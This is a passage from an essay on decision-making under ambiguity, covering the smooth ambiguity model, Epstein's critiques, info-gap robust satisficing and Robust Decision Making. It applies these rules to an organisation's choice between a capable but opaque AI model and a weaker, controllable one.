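so the opponent multiplies the odds of the bad hypothesis by e^(110/κ). Putting this *q* back into the formula gives −κ ln(0.8e^(−90/κ) + 0.2e^(20/κ)), which is the certainty equivalent above with *a* = 1/κ. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, give the general version of this result.

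| *a* | Price κ | Weight chosen for the bad hypothesis | Expected value at that weight | Penalty added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.43 | 43 | 13 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.69 | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.98 | −18 | 30 | 12 |

The case of *a* = 0.02 shows why these weights are not beliefs. An organisation that believed the bad hypothesis had a probability of 0.69 would value the capable model at 14 and keep the weaker one. The ambiguity-averse organisation considers that weight but discounts it because it is far from 0.2, so it values the capable model at 42 and chooses it.

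*Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) describes a related approach that limits the distance from the benchmark instead of penalising it. The decision-maker takes the worst case among all models within a fixed relative entropy of the benchmark. This is maxmin with a set built around a best estimate. In the worked example, the organisation would reject the capable model once the limit exceeded about 0.29, which is the relative entropy at the break-even weight of 0.545.

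The result depends on which probabilities the opponent may change. Hansen and Miao point out that robust control usually penalises changes to the overall distribution of outcomes, whereas the smooth rule corresponds to penalising changes to the weights alone. The capable model leaves the organisation with −900 in 3.2% of years on average and 100 in the rest. A model with a documented failure rate of 3.2% has the same distribution, so the usual penalty lowers the value of both equally. With κ at 100, both are worth about −556, compared with about −500 for the weaker model. An organisation using the usual penalty guards against errors in its forecast of outcomes and would pay nothing extra for the documented model. Only the penalty on the weights produces ambiguity aversion in the sense used here.

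### Epstein's urns

The economist Larry Epstein challenged the foundations of the smooth model with two thought experiments. In *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference* (Epstein, 2010), an urn holds three balls, one red and the others blue or green. The colours of those other two depend on a draw from a second urn, which holds one ball labelled *r* and two labelled *b* or *g* in unknown proportion. Drawing *r* gives one ball of each colour, *b* gives one red and two blue, and *g* gives one red and two green.

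Someone who avoids ambiguity should prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and betting on the label *r* to betting on *b*. But the axioms require expected utility for bets on the hypotheses, and the labels are the hypotheses, so the model cannot produce Ellsberg's pattern for bets on the labels. Epstein thinks this is backwards, because the labels are more ambiguous than the colors. People know nothing about the mix of *b* and *g*, but they know that blue has a chance of at least 1/9, since *r* comes up a third of the time and one ball in three is then blue.

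A variation concerns the separation of belief from attitude. Suppose the labelled urn has 90 balls, 30 of them marked *r*, and people then learn that at least 20 are marked *b* and at least 20 are marked *g*. A bet on blue now seems less ambiguous. But by symmetry the three labels are equally likely before and after the news, so the weights stay the same and only a change in φ could make the bet more attractive. If φ changes with the information, it depends on the situation as well as the person, and researchers cannot measure it in one setting and apply it in another.

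In another variation, people learn that the mix in the labelled urn matches their own weights, so all the probabilities are known. Yet with the same weights and the same φ, they would still avoid blue. Epstein concludes that the model links ambiguity aversion to a mistake in combining known probabilities.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein had listed the wrong hypotheses. People don't know what the labelled urn contains, so the hypotheses should be its possible contents. In the paper's version, the urn has six balls. Two are marked *r*, and the other four can be split between *b* and *g* in five ways. Across these cases, the chance of drawing blue ranges from 1/9 to 5/9 and the chance of drawing *b* from 0 to 2/3, while red and *r* stay at 1/3. With a concave φ, people avoid both ambiguous bets, and avoid *b* more strongly, as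 Epstein thought they should. Learning that the urn has at least one *b* and one *g* rules out the two most extreme hypotheses and makes a bet on blue more attractive without any change in φ. With full information, only one hypothesis remains, and the person simply averages.

Epstein had expected an answer of this kind and objected that if an analyst can always enlarge the list of hypotheses, the axiom about bets on them is impossible to refute. The reply is that the list should include whatever information the person has, and an analyst can settle what that is before seeing any choices. This is a good answer for urns, whose contents the experimenter describes in full, but an organisation has to decide for itself what its 0.2 means.

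Suppose the supplier's records show that exactly one in five copies of the capable model comes from a bad batch, and nobody can tell which copies are bad. The 0.2 is then a known frequency, and the model is worth 68 whatever the value of *a*. If the share of bad copies is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the model is worth 79 or 57, and an organisation with an *a* of 0.05 values it at about 65. If there is only one model and the 0.2 is the safety team's opinion about it, the same organisation values it at 12. The average failure rate is 3.2% in all three cases.

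The simplest objection to the smooth rule is that anyone who has weights for the hypotheses should just use them to take an average. That is clearly right for the bad batches. For the safety team's opinion, the argument for extra caution is that the 0.2 is poorly founded. But the rule treats 0.2 as an exact weight and puts all the caution into φ, so a number meant to describe temperament also has to reflect the quality of the evidence. An organisation with an *a* of 0.05 gives up 38 units a year by its own estimate, and it should at least check what the 0.2 is based on before accepting that loss.

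### Two independent doubts

Epstein's other thought experiment uses two urns, each with 50 balls, red and blue in unknown proportion, filled by people who have never been in contact. Epstein thinks a person who likes a bet on red from either urn equally well would gain nothing by tossing a coin to choose between them, because neither bet hedges the other. He also expects an ambiguity-averse person to prefer a plain 50–50 lottery to a particular mixed bet that depends on both urns. Maxmin allows both preferences, but the smooth rule with a concave φ does not.

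Klibanoff and colleagues think the coin toss helps because it halves the exposure to each urn, and the two urns are unlikely to both be unfavourable. This is ordinary diversification. They cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji that found some evidence that ambiguity-averse people prefer the mixture. Under maxmin, the coin toss has no benefit because it does not change the worst case, in which both urns are unfavourable.

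Suppose two unrelated developers each offer a capable model with the same figures as in the worked example, and an organisation gives half its work to each. The combination is worth 90 if both models are good (probability 0.64), 35 if only one is (0.32), and −20 if both are bad (0.04). With an *a* of 0.05, the combination is worth about 35 under the smooth rule, compared with 12 for either capable model alone and 30 for the weaker, controllable model. Under maxmin the combination is still worth −20, so the organisation would choose the weaker model. The smooth answer is more sensible if the doubts about the two capable models are independent, but developers who train their models in similar ways may produce models with the same fault.

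### Can an organisation measure its ambiguity aversion?

Epstein criticised financial economists for taking a value of φ from experiments with urns and using it to explain asset prices. In the worked example, the same method can turn a mild reluctance to bet on an urn into something close to maxmin. Suppose a board member values a $100 bet on an unknown urn at $45 instead of $50, while thinking it equally likely that every ball wins and that every ball loses. With an exponential φ, this implies that *a* is about 0.004 per dollar. If a unit in the worked example is worth $10,000, *a* is 40 per unit, and the capable model is worth almost exactly −20. It would still be worth about −19.8 if the bad hypothesis had a weight of one in a thousand.

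The studies that Epstein discusses used a power function, which avoids this problem because multiplying every value by the same number does not change the ranking. But a power function does not work for options that may have a negative value, such as the capable model.

With the exponential form, the size of the decision matters. Ten hospitals that each have an *a* of 0.01 would each value the capable model at 56 and buy it. A chain that owned all ten and had the same *a* would have possible values of 900 and −200, and would value the capable model at −39, compared with 300 for the weaker one. More caution may be reasonable here, since a bad model would fail at all ten sites. Under Hill's rule, higher stakes also require more confidence.

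But the same arithmetic can make the choice depend on the accounting period. An organisation with an *a* of 0.05 rejects the capable model on yearly figures. If it divides every value by twelve and decides monthly with the same *a*, it buys the capable model, which is now worth 5.3 a month against 2.5 for the weaker one. To get the same answer as on yearly figures, it has to multiply *a* by twelve. Hansen and Miao found a similar effect in a model of decisions over very short intervals, where caution about the weights disappears unless the penalty κ shrinks in proportion to the interval. Economists often carry a risk-aversion parameter from one setting to another, but Hansen and Miao warn against doing this mechanically for ambiguity, and note that the axioms give little guidance.

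People's ambiguity aversion may not be constant. Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, cites experiments by Baillon and Placido in which it tended to fall as people became better off. Klibanoff and colleagues' model already allowed for this. With a logarithmic φ, for example, a person prefers a certain expected value of 0.18 to an equal chance of 0.1 and 0.3, but reverses the choice once 50 is added to every value. Ozbek's model also lets the weights, as well as φ, vary with how well off the person is, and Ozbek describes comparisons that could show which of them has changed. A hospital that becomes more willing to use an opaque model after a good year may have become less averse to ambiguity, or may have come to think the bad hypothesis less likely.

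Letting the organisation choose *a* freely also makes its decisions harder to criticise. *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* (Battigalli, Cerreia‐Vioglio and colleagues, 2016) proves that the more ambiguity averse someone is, the more actions some belief can justify. Suppose the organisation could also buy the capable model with heavy human checking, worth 55 on the benign hypothesis and 0 on the bad one. An organisation that averages would never find this the best option, whatever weights it used. With an *a* of 0.05 and a weight of 0.1 on the bad hypothesis, it is worth 37, more than the weaker model's 30 or the unchecked capable model's 25. It may well be a good choice, but an outsider can no longer dismiss it as a mistake.

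An organisation that wants to use the rule could therefore set *a* by asking its board what documented failure rate it would accept in place of the capable model's uncertain one, given the actual stakes and time period. It should do so before comparing suppliers, or it may set *a* to support a choice that someone already prefers.

### Where the weights come from

If the weights measure a person's confidence in various beliefs, it is hard to say what evidence could reveal them. There is also no clear reason to stop at second-order beliefs, since the person could be unsure of those too. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, avoid both problems by treating the hypotheses as competing statistical models of the world and the weights as an ordinary prior over them.

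They require the hypotheses to be identifiable, meaning that some observation could in principle show which is true. A long enough record would distinguish a yearly failure rate of 1% from one of 12%. It is less clear what observation would show whether a model behaves well only because it has not yet had the right opportunity to misbehave.

The original axioms assume that an analyst can observe bets on the hypotheses themselves. Denti and Pomatto need only choices between ordinary options. They look for events that obey the sure-thing principle, so that the person has a clear preference both if the event happens and if it doesn't. These events show which questions the person considers relevant. Their main axiom is that if the person prefers one option to another given every such event, mixing both options with any third one must not reverse that preference.

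In the worked example, the organisation prefers the capable model if the benign hypothesis is true and the weaker one if it is false. Hedging can be worthwhile as a result, and the axiom allows preferences that break standard independence. If the capable model were better under both hypotheses, no mixture could reverse the choice.

From these axioms, Denti and Pomatto prove that a person's choices determine both the weights and φ, up to changes of scale that make no difference. If the person simply averages, however, their choices determine only the averaged forecast, such as the 3.2% in the worked example. The result answers much of Epstein's complaint that the separation of belief from attitude has no clear basis in behaviour. *Second-Order Representations* (Evren, 2024) also derives a unique second-order belief from choices, for a person who updates it by Bayes' rule.

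Neither result determines what an organisation's weights should be. The theorems recover weights from a complete ranking of a very rich set of options, whereas a company may choose an AI model once a year. In practice, someone has to propose the 0.2, perhaps from the record of earlier models or the opinions of several testers. Denti and Pomatto give a similar example of a policymaker facing a new virus. Epidemiologists disagree about what drives its spread, and adopting any one of their models is a matter of judgement.

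The list of hypotheses may also be incomplete. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a draft chapter on Hansen's website, separates uncertainty about the weights on hypotheses from uncertainty about the hypotheses themselves. If the capable model's true failure rate is 20%, the model is worth −100 a year. An organisation that considers only failure rates of 1% and 12% will never value it below −20, however large it makes *a*.

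## Robust satisficing: seeking a good enough result despite error

Unlike maxmin and the smooth rule, robust satisficing does not need a complete list of the failure rates a model might have. The organisation decides what result would be good enough, then chooses the option that would still deliver it if the estimates were badly wrong.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for settling on an option that is good enough. He thought people had to do this because finding the best option takes more calculation than a human mind can manage. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) give a different reason in *What Makes a Good Decision*. The information needed to find the best option often doesn't exist, so even unlimited powers of calculation would not be enough.

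Schwartz and colleagues' main example is a student with offers from half a dozen colleges. The usual advice is to score each college on everything that matters, weight the scores by importance, and pick the highest total. But both the scores and the weights are guesses, since a 17-year-old may lose interest in field biology. Schwartz and colleagues advise the student to choose the college that would stay satisfactory through the widest range of such errors. If Brown has three relevant biologists and Swarthmore has one, a student at Brown can lose a professor and still have someone to learn from. Similarly, a saver who needs $1 million to retire can look for the investments that would produce it under the widest range of conditions, without knowing which has the highest expected return.

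Proponents of robust satisficing regard it as the correct standard whenever probabilities are unavailable, and sometimes when they are available. The best few options may be too close to rank, yet differ greatly in how well they would turn out if things went wrong. Two AI models with almost the same test scores could differ in this way.

### How wrong can the estimate be?

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, turned the idea into a method called info-gap decision theory. An analyst starts with a best estimate of the unknown quantity and a unit for measuring its error, but does not have to say how large the error really is. The horizon of error, *h*, is the number of units of error the analyst allows for. At *h* = 0, only the estimate is possible. As *h* grows, the set of possible values spreads out around the estimate, usually without limit.

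The analyst also sets a requirement *r*, the lowest acceptable result. The robustness of an option *f* is then

ĥ(*f*, *r*) = the largest *h* at which the worst result of *f*, over all values within *h* units of the estimate, is still at least *r*.

The rule is to choose the option with the greatest robustness. Raising the requirement leaves less room for error. If the requirement equals the predicted result, robustness is zero, because the smallest error in the wrong direction would make the option fall short.

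In *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, Ben-Haim (2020) uses robust satisficing to explain a version of Ellsberg's experiment. The known urn holds 51 black balls and 49 white ones, and most people prefer it for a bet on either colour. Suppose someone estimates that half the balls in the unknown urn are white, but allows for errors five times as large, as a share of the estimate, as for the known urn. This person should bet on white from the unknown urn only if they require a chance of winning of at least about 48.8%. For someone content with 48%, the known urn is more than twice as robust. On this account, people avoid the unknown urn because they accept a slightly lower estimated chance of winning in exchange for more certainty about it.

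### The innovation dilemma

*Policy Dilemma of Innovation* (Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt, 2013) applies robust satisficing to the "innovation dilemma". A new option is expected to give a better result than the familiar one, but people know much less about it, so it could also turn out worse. *Innovation Dilemmas* (Ben-Haim, 2020) gives the example of new water-supply technologies that should cost less than standard ones but are less familiar. The choice between a capable, opaque AI model and a weaker, controllable one has the same structure.

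Their main case is the light brown apple moth, an Australian insect that reportedly feeds on more than 250 types of plant. Officials first detected it in California in 2007. Some experts thought it was harmless and had been there for decades. Others thought it would do serious damage unless the government acted. A third view was that it was harmful but nothing would help.

Ben-Haim and colleagues use figures typical of the dispute. Doing nothing has an estimated loss of $1.1 billion a year, with an error unit of $0.2 billion. An eradication programme would cost $0.09 billion and reduce the estimated loss to $0.55 billion. But its error unit is also $0.55 billion, because the programme might fail or do damage of its own, for instance to people's health. If *L* is the largest total loss that officials will accept, in billions, the robustness of each policy is

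(*L* − 1.1)/0.2 for doing nothing, and (*L* − 0.64)/0.55 for the programme.

The two policies are equally robust when *L* is about 1.4. If officials cannot accept a loss above $1.2 billion, the programme has a robustness of 1.0, against 0.5 for doing nothing. If they can accept a loss of $2 billion, doing nothing is more robust, at 4.5 against 2.5. So the policy with the better estimate is preferable only if officials have a strict limit on losses.

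Even then, a robustness of 1.0 may be too low to rely on. If officials think the error could be several units, they can't trust either policy to keep the loss below $1.2 billion and have to plan for a larger loss, which favours doing nothing. There is no dilemma if they are 70% confident in the experts who think the moth is harmless, because doing nothing then has both the lower estimated loss and the smaller error.

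In reality, the authorities began an eradication programme that included aerial spraying. A state court suspended the spraying in 2008, and officials later decided that the moth had spread too far to eradicate.

### The worked example with a requirement

Suppose the organisation uses the capable model's average failure rate, 3.2%, as its estimate, with an error unit of 3 percentage points, and estimates the weaker model's rate at 1%, with a unit of 0.2 points. These units are reasonable as standard errors, the usual measure of sampling error. They correspond to about 34 years of experience with the capable model and about 2,500 with the weaker one, for example 500 organisations using it for five years each.

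At a horizon of *h*, the capable model is worth at least

100 − 1,000 × (0.032 + 0.03*h*) = 68 − 30*h*,

and the weaker model at least 30 − 2*h*. Setting each equal to the requirement *r* gives a robustness of (68 − *r*)/30 for the capable model and (30 − *r*)/2 for the weaker one, or zero if the result is negative.

| Required value per year | Robustness of the capable model | Robustness of the weaker model | Choice |
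|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 15 | Weaker |
| 10 | 1.9 | 10 | Weaker |
| 20 | 1.6 | 5 | Weaker |
| 25 | 1.4 | 2.5 | Weaker |
| 29 | 1.3 | 0.5 | Capable |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0 | Capable |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0 | Capable |

The two models are equally robust, at 1.36, when the requirement is about 27.3. An organisation should choose the weaker model if it needs less than this and the capable one if it needs more. The weaker model could meet a requirement above 30 only if it failed less often than estimated, and it could not meet one above 40 even if it never failed. A firm that will close unless it gains 50 units a year therefore has a good reason to use the capable model, even though it barely knows that model's risks.

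That reason does not make the capable model safe. It meets a requirement of 40 as long as its failure rate is no more than 6%, but under the bad hypothesis the rate is 12%, which is 2.9 units above the estimate. The firm might do better to look for a third option or check whether it needs 40.

The table also depends heavily on the error units. For a requirement of 20, the capable model's failure rate could rise by 4.8 points before the model missed the requirement, and the weaker model's by 1 point. The weaker model counts as more robust because its unit is 15 times smaller. Ben-Haim and colleagues suggest using the estimate as the unit when analysts have no separate measure of error, which would be 3.2 points for the capable model and 1 point for the weaker one. The switch then comes at a requirement of about 12.7, and an organisation that needs 20 should buy the capable model.

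*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger's criticism that writers on info-gap often fail to discuss such choices. An organisation can at least base its units on records. It should use a larger unit for the weaker model if that model's tasks have changed, because the 2,500 years of experience may then have little bearing on the new tasks.

### Robust Decision Making

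Robust Decision Making, or RDM, starts from many possible futures, whereas info-gap starts from a single estimate. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed RDM around 2000 at RAND, a US research organisation, for long-term planning. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) says that relying on predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, when the world is changing fast.

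Traditional scenario planning uses two or three stories about the future. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts run a computer model thousands to millions of times to test a plan against a wide range of conditions. Algorithms then search the results for the combinations of conditions that make the plan fail. Planners can then revise the plan and test it again. Lempert's slides describe a search for weaknesses in a Sacramento transport plan that had to improve mobility while meeting strict greenhouse-gas targets.

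*Tough enough* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early study in which Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for new energy technology. They simulated a varied population of energy users and compared a tax, a subsidy, and both together. There were too many combinations of assumptions to test, so they used an algorithm to select 1,611 representative ones, then varied the five assumptions that mattered most. In each scenario, they measured each policy's regret, which is how far it fell short of the best policy in that scenario. Combining the tax and the subsidy could beat the tax alone if users had varied preferences and the technology either brought increasing returns to scale or let people learn about it by adopting it. Finally, they searched the full range of assumptions for counterexamples.

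Recent work on AI mostly recommends this kind of planning rather than carrying it out. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments use RDM to decide which emergency capabilities to build, since they cannot afford everything that a broad set of AI scenarios would require. They would favour capabilities that are useful in many futures or that protect cheaply against the most severe ones, and would revisit the choice when conditions reached agreed signposts.

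*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends that decision-makers build scenarios from forecasts of when AI will match human abilities, rather than plan around a single date. It also recommends that they agree on triggers for changing the plan, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. A forum post, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, describes existing AI scenarios as "much more illustrative than comprehensive".

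An organisation could run a small version for its own choice of model. Suppose it needs 28 units a year. It considers 24 scenarios, which combine four failure rates for the capable model (1%, 3%, 6% and 12%), three sizes of loss from a failure of either model (500, 1,000 and 2,000), and two values for the capable model's yearly benefit (100, or 70 if staff have to check its work). The weaker model's yearly benefit stays at 40 and its failure rate at 1%.

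The capable model reaches 28 in 15 scenarios and the weaker model in 16. In eight of the capable model's nine failures, the loss is 1,000 or more, so limiting the loss might improve the plan. If a cap on payments keeps each loss to 500 but reduces the yearly benefit by 10, the capable model reaches 28 in 21 scenarios and falls short only when the 12% failure rate coincides with the lower benefit. With the same cap, the weaker model gets 25 units in every scenario and never reaches 28. The search has therefore produced a better plan than either of the original two.

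### Is info-gap a form of maxmin?

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap since 2006. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he rejects Ben-Haim's claim that the theory is radically different from earlier ones and proves that its robustness calculation is a case of Abraham Wald's maximin. *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (2011) gives a shorter proof.

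In the proof, the calculation is a game against nature. The organisation names a model and a horizon *h*, and nature then picks the worst failure rate within that horizon. The organisation scores *h* if the model still meets the requirement and minus infinity if it doesn't. A model's robustness is the best score it can guarantee, so an organisation that maximises robustness is playing maximin.

Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the two rules can lead to different choices. A maximin chooser has to know how large the error could be, and picks the option with the best guaranteed result. In the worked example, suppose the error could be as large as 2.9 units, just enough to include the bad hypothesis. The capable model then guarantees −20 and the weaker model about 24, so a maximin chooser picks the weaker model. But if the organisation needs 40, a robust satisficer picks the capable model, because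 the weaker one would fall short even with no error.

Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe a robust satisficing choice as maximin by assuming a suitable limit on the error. Here the observer would assume that the organisation expects an error of at most 0.9 units. But the organisation expects an error of up to 2.9 units, and it should not change its beliefs to make the guaranteed result look acceptable.

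The proof and the reply are compatible, because Sniedovich's game measures the size of the tolerated error, while Ben-Haim's comparison measures the yearly value. Which rule is better depends on what happens when the organisation falls short. If anything below 40 means bankruptcy, the capable model is the only real chance of survival. If a result of −20 would be much worse than 24, the guaranteed result matters and the weaker model is a sensible choice.

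### The trouble with starting from a guess

Sniedovich's second objection is more damaging. Info-gap searches outwards from one estimate and stops at the first value that misses the requirement, so values further away do not affect the result. For a requirement of 20, the capable model tolerates a failure rate of up to 8%. Its robustness is 1.6 whether the evidence rules out rates above 12% or allows rates up to 50%. Sniedovich argues that under severe uncertainty the estimate is likely to be substantially wrong, so searching near it is a poor test of the whole range.

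In Sniedovich's example, an investor divides money between two securities and needs an average of 10 per unit. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put three fifths of the money in the first security, which gives a robustness of 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the most robust choice is an even split, and the robustness rises to 14.1. An investor who is very unsure of the estimates has no reason to trust either answer more. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, on Sniedovich's website, calls info-gap a "voodoo decision theory" because it is supposed to produce reliable decisions from an estimate that may be no better than a rumour.

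Ben-Haim denies that the analysis is local, since the horizon can expand without limit. The estimate influences the decision, but the analyst asks only how wrong the estimate can be before the decision fails, without assuming that it is right. This describes the method fairly but does not answer Sniedovich's point. A model that tolerates an error of 1.6 units around a bad estimate may fail at the true value, and the analyst cannot tell this from its robustness.

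The worked example has a simple form of this problem. The 3.2% estimate is an average of the failure rates under the two hypotheses, and the rate is not 3.2% under either one. The organisation can repeat the calculation starting from each hypothesis's failure rate, as Sniedovich recommends doing with other possible estimates.

| Estimated failure rate of the capable model | Choice if 20 is required | Choice if 40 is required |
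|---|---|---|
| 1% | Weaker | Capable |
| 3.2% | Weaker | Capable |
| 12% | Weaker | Neither |

With a requirement of 20, the organisation chooses the weaker model from every starting point, so it can act without settling which hypothesis is true. It would have to settle that first if the requirement were 40. Info-gap is much easier to defend when the choice is the same from every starting point, which takes a few minutes to check.

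### Hidden probabilities

Supporters of robust satisficing often say that it avoids probabilities. According to Schwartz and colleagues, an analyst can estimate that the sea will rise 1 cm a decade and look for the policy that tolerates the largest error in that estimate, without assuming anything about how likely the errors are.

Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that RDM can do without probabilities. Its supporters look for plans that succeed across a wide range of futures, but comparing the width of ranges requires a way to measure them, and that measure may behave just like a probability. They cite a 1972 definition of robustness by Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, which scores a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that remain possible after it. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged that using this score is equivalent to treating every outcome as equally likely and valuing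 each acceptable outcome at 1 and every other at 0.

The capable model succeeded in 15 of the 24 scenarios, or 63%. If the analyst adds failure rates of 10% and 14% to represent the bad hypothesis more finely, there are 36 scenarios and the capable model succeeds in 17, or 47%. The weaker model's share stays at two thirds. The capable model now looks much less robust, although the analyst has learned nothing new about either model and has only given the high failure rates more weight.

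Mogensen and Thorstad partly defend robust satisficing when analysts compare plans across many probability estimates. Probabilities are assigned to possibilities of which exactly one is true. If the evidence is so poor that no single estimate is the right one, a measure over the estimates is not a probability. But they find the objection harder to answer when analysts count possible futures, because exactly one of those will happen.

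Info-gap's error units raise a similar difficulty, even though the method doesn't count anything. An organisation that treats 3 points of error in one model as equal to 0.2 points in the other needs a reason, and the natural reason is that errors of those sizes are about equally likely. The standard errors used earlier are also estimates from probability theory.

Under certain conditions, the more robust option is also the more likely to meet the requirement, even though nobody knows the probabilities. Ben-Haim sees this as an advantage of robust satisficing. The connection would hold in the worked example if the errors, measured in each model's own units, followed the same distribution for both models, but it does not hold in general. For example, under the two original hypotheses, the capable model has an 80% chance of being worth 90, but its robustness is zero for any requirement above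 68.

### Why stop at good enough?

A planner could also look for the option that is *best* under the widest range of probability estimates. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this with an election in which each estimate votes for its favourite option. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which each voter can support every acceptable candidate.

Approval voting is less vulnerable to split votes than counting only the probability estimates under which each model is best. Suppose an organisation considers 100 estimates, and the capable model is best under 60 and the weaker model under 40. A second supplier then offers a near copy of the capable model, and each of the two is best under 30. The weaker model now wins with 40, although it hasn't changed. If approval voting instead counts every estimate under which a model is worth at least 20 units, adding the copy doesn't lower the original's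 count.

For the same reason, Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed requirement to the regret that RDM analysts usually measure. Suppose "good enough" means within 50 units of the best model available. A model worth 90 stops qualifying when a supplier announces one worth 150, although the first model's performance hasn't changed. Lempert and colleagues defend regret because decision-makers don't want a choice to look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a catastrophe is bad even if nothing could have prevented it, so a fixed threshold suits catastrophic risks better. AI developers already use something like this when they set risk thresholds for releasing a model. But Mogensen and Thorstad admit that other voting methods might be better still, and regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule.

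A more practical objection is that the rule ignores any value above the requirement. An organisation that needs 20 units chooses the weaker model, worth 30, and gives up another 38 units a year by its own estimate. This would make sense if the organisation had no use for the extra value, but few are in that position.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest avoiding this problem by treating robustness as a condition that options must meet, then using other grounds to choose among those that do. If the organisation asks for a robustness of 1.5 at a requirement of 20, both models pass and it can take the capable one for its higher estimate. If it asks for 3, enough to cover the bad hypothesis, only the weaker model passes. The organisation still has to decide how much robustness is enough, but it no longer has to give up a higher estimate for more robustness than it wants.

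### A heuristic for institutions

These objections are strongest if robust satisficing is a theory of what makes a decision right. Thorstad defends RDM and similar methods only as heuristics that help institutions make decisions. Similarly, people can accept default options because they find that doing so works fairly well, without believing that being the default makes an option right.

Thorstad's example is the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which had to decide how high to build London's flood defences so that they would last until 2100. Walls that are too low could lead to a catastrophe, but building them higher than necessary wastes taxpayers' money. The planners could not get reliable local predictions that far ahead from climate models. With RDM, planners can test different wall heights against many combinations of water level and urban development, add new designs as weaknesses appear,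 and repeat the process until they understand the trade-offs.

Like other heuristics, the method leaves out some relevant information to focus on what matters most. It also includes steps that formal decision theory usually takes as given, such as finding the options and building the model. Thorstad thinks it suits institutions because they can carry out long analyses, deliberate in groups, face high stakes, and have to explain their decisions. It also applies more widely than a company's own rules of thumb, such as Cisco's rule of buying only firms with at most 75 employees, at least 75% of them engineers.

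This defence answers much of the complaint about hidden probabilities, because a procedure can be useful even if it contains a few rough judgements. A hospital committee that cannot agree on how likely the bad hypothesis is may still agree that it needs 20 units a year and wants to know what would prevent it from getting them. But the defence replaces a philosophical question with an empirical one, whether institutions that use these methods make better decisions.

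There is little evidence on this. Mogensen and Thorstad note that nobody can yet observe the long-run effects of policies shaped by RDM, and that existing studies look mainly at how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them. Choices between AI models should be easier to study, because organisations make them often and see many of the results within a year or two. An organisation that recorded its estimate, error unit and requirement for each purchase could later check how often the true error was larger than it had allowed for. Serious failures are rare, so hospitals or insurers that pooled these records would learn much faster than any one of them alone.

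## Is ambiguity aversion rational?

All three families of rules can lead an organisation to keep the weaker model even though, by its own best estimate, the capable one is worth more than twice as much. Critics who call this a mistake need a test of rationality. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use Gilboa and Schmeidler's, which counts a choice as rational if the person doesn't regret it after seeing an analysis that contains no new facts. The conjunction fallacy fails this test. People often judge an event less likely than one particular way it could happen, and they are embarrassed when someone explains why that is impossible. Ellsberg's choices are harder to classify, since Raiffa felt guilty about breaking the axioms and Marschak did not.

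### The argument from the sure-thing principle

The oldest argument against ambiguity aversion is that it is irrational because it violates the sure-thing principle, which rational preferences obey. Under this principle, a preference between two options should not depend on events in which they give the same result.

The urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones establishes the second premise. Bet A pays on red and bet B pays on black. Bets C and D are the same two bets with $100 added on yellow, so someone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D, but most people choose A and D.

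The first premise rests on reasoning by cases. If the ball is yellow, the choice makes no difference. If it isn't, the person is choosing between red and black in both problems, and it is hard to see why a payment on yellow should affect that choice.

The same pattern can arise with AI models. Suppose two suppliers sell capable models built with rival safety methods, and experts agree that exactly one method works but not on which one. The model with the working method is worth 90 units a year and the other is worth −20. The weaker model is worth 30 as before. An organisation that uses maxmin would reject both capable models, since either could be the one worth −20. It then considers tossing a coin to decide what to buy.

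| If heads | If tails | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Weaker model | 30 |
| First supplier's model | Weaker model | 5 |
| Weaker model | Second supplier's model | 5 |
| First supplier's model | Second supplier's model | 35 |

The first two rows differ only if the coin lands heads, and so do the last two. The organisation prefers the weaker model in the first pair but the first supplier's model in the second, so its preference on heads depends on what it would have got on tails.

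A defender can answer that the two halves of the plan hedge each other. Whichever method works, the coin gives an even chance of getting the good model, so the plan is worth 35. The payment on yellow has the same effect in Bet D, which has a known chance of winning only because it pays on both uncertain colours. This explains why an ambiguity-averse person cares about the other event before the draw, but not why they should still care once they know it hasn't happened. The argument from choices over time is about that question.

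Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, object to the first premise differently. They find the sure-thing principle attractive when the events are a natural part of the problem. Drawing a yellow ball is such an event, because the person can check the ball's colour afterwards. In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, the analyst has to invent the events. Each state of the world specifies a draw from both urns, although the person will draw from only one. Showing a violation requires the event that the two draws would have had different colours, which nobody will ever observe. The axioms also require the person to rank 16 conceivable bets, although only four are on offer.

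A choice between two AI models usually resembles the two-urn problem. Each model might or might not have a serious failure this year, which gives four states. With four possible yearly results (100, −900, 40 and −960), there are 256 conceivable options, including one that yields 100 if exactly one model would have failed and −960 otherwise. Only two of these options are available, and the organisation normally sees how only one of them turns out. This weakens the demand that it rank all 256 consistently. This objection to the demand is much weaker if the organisation runs the other model in the background on the same cases, as many could.

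### The argument from choices over time

A second argument applies when people learn something and then choose again. It uses two properties, which Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* defines roughly as follows.

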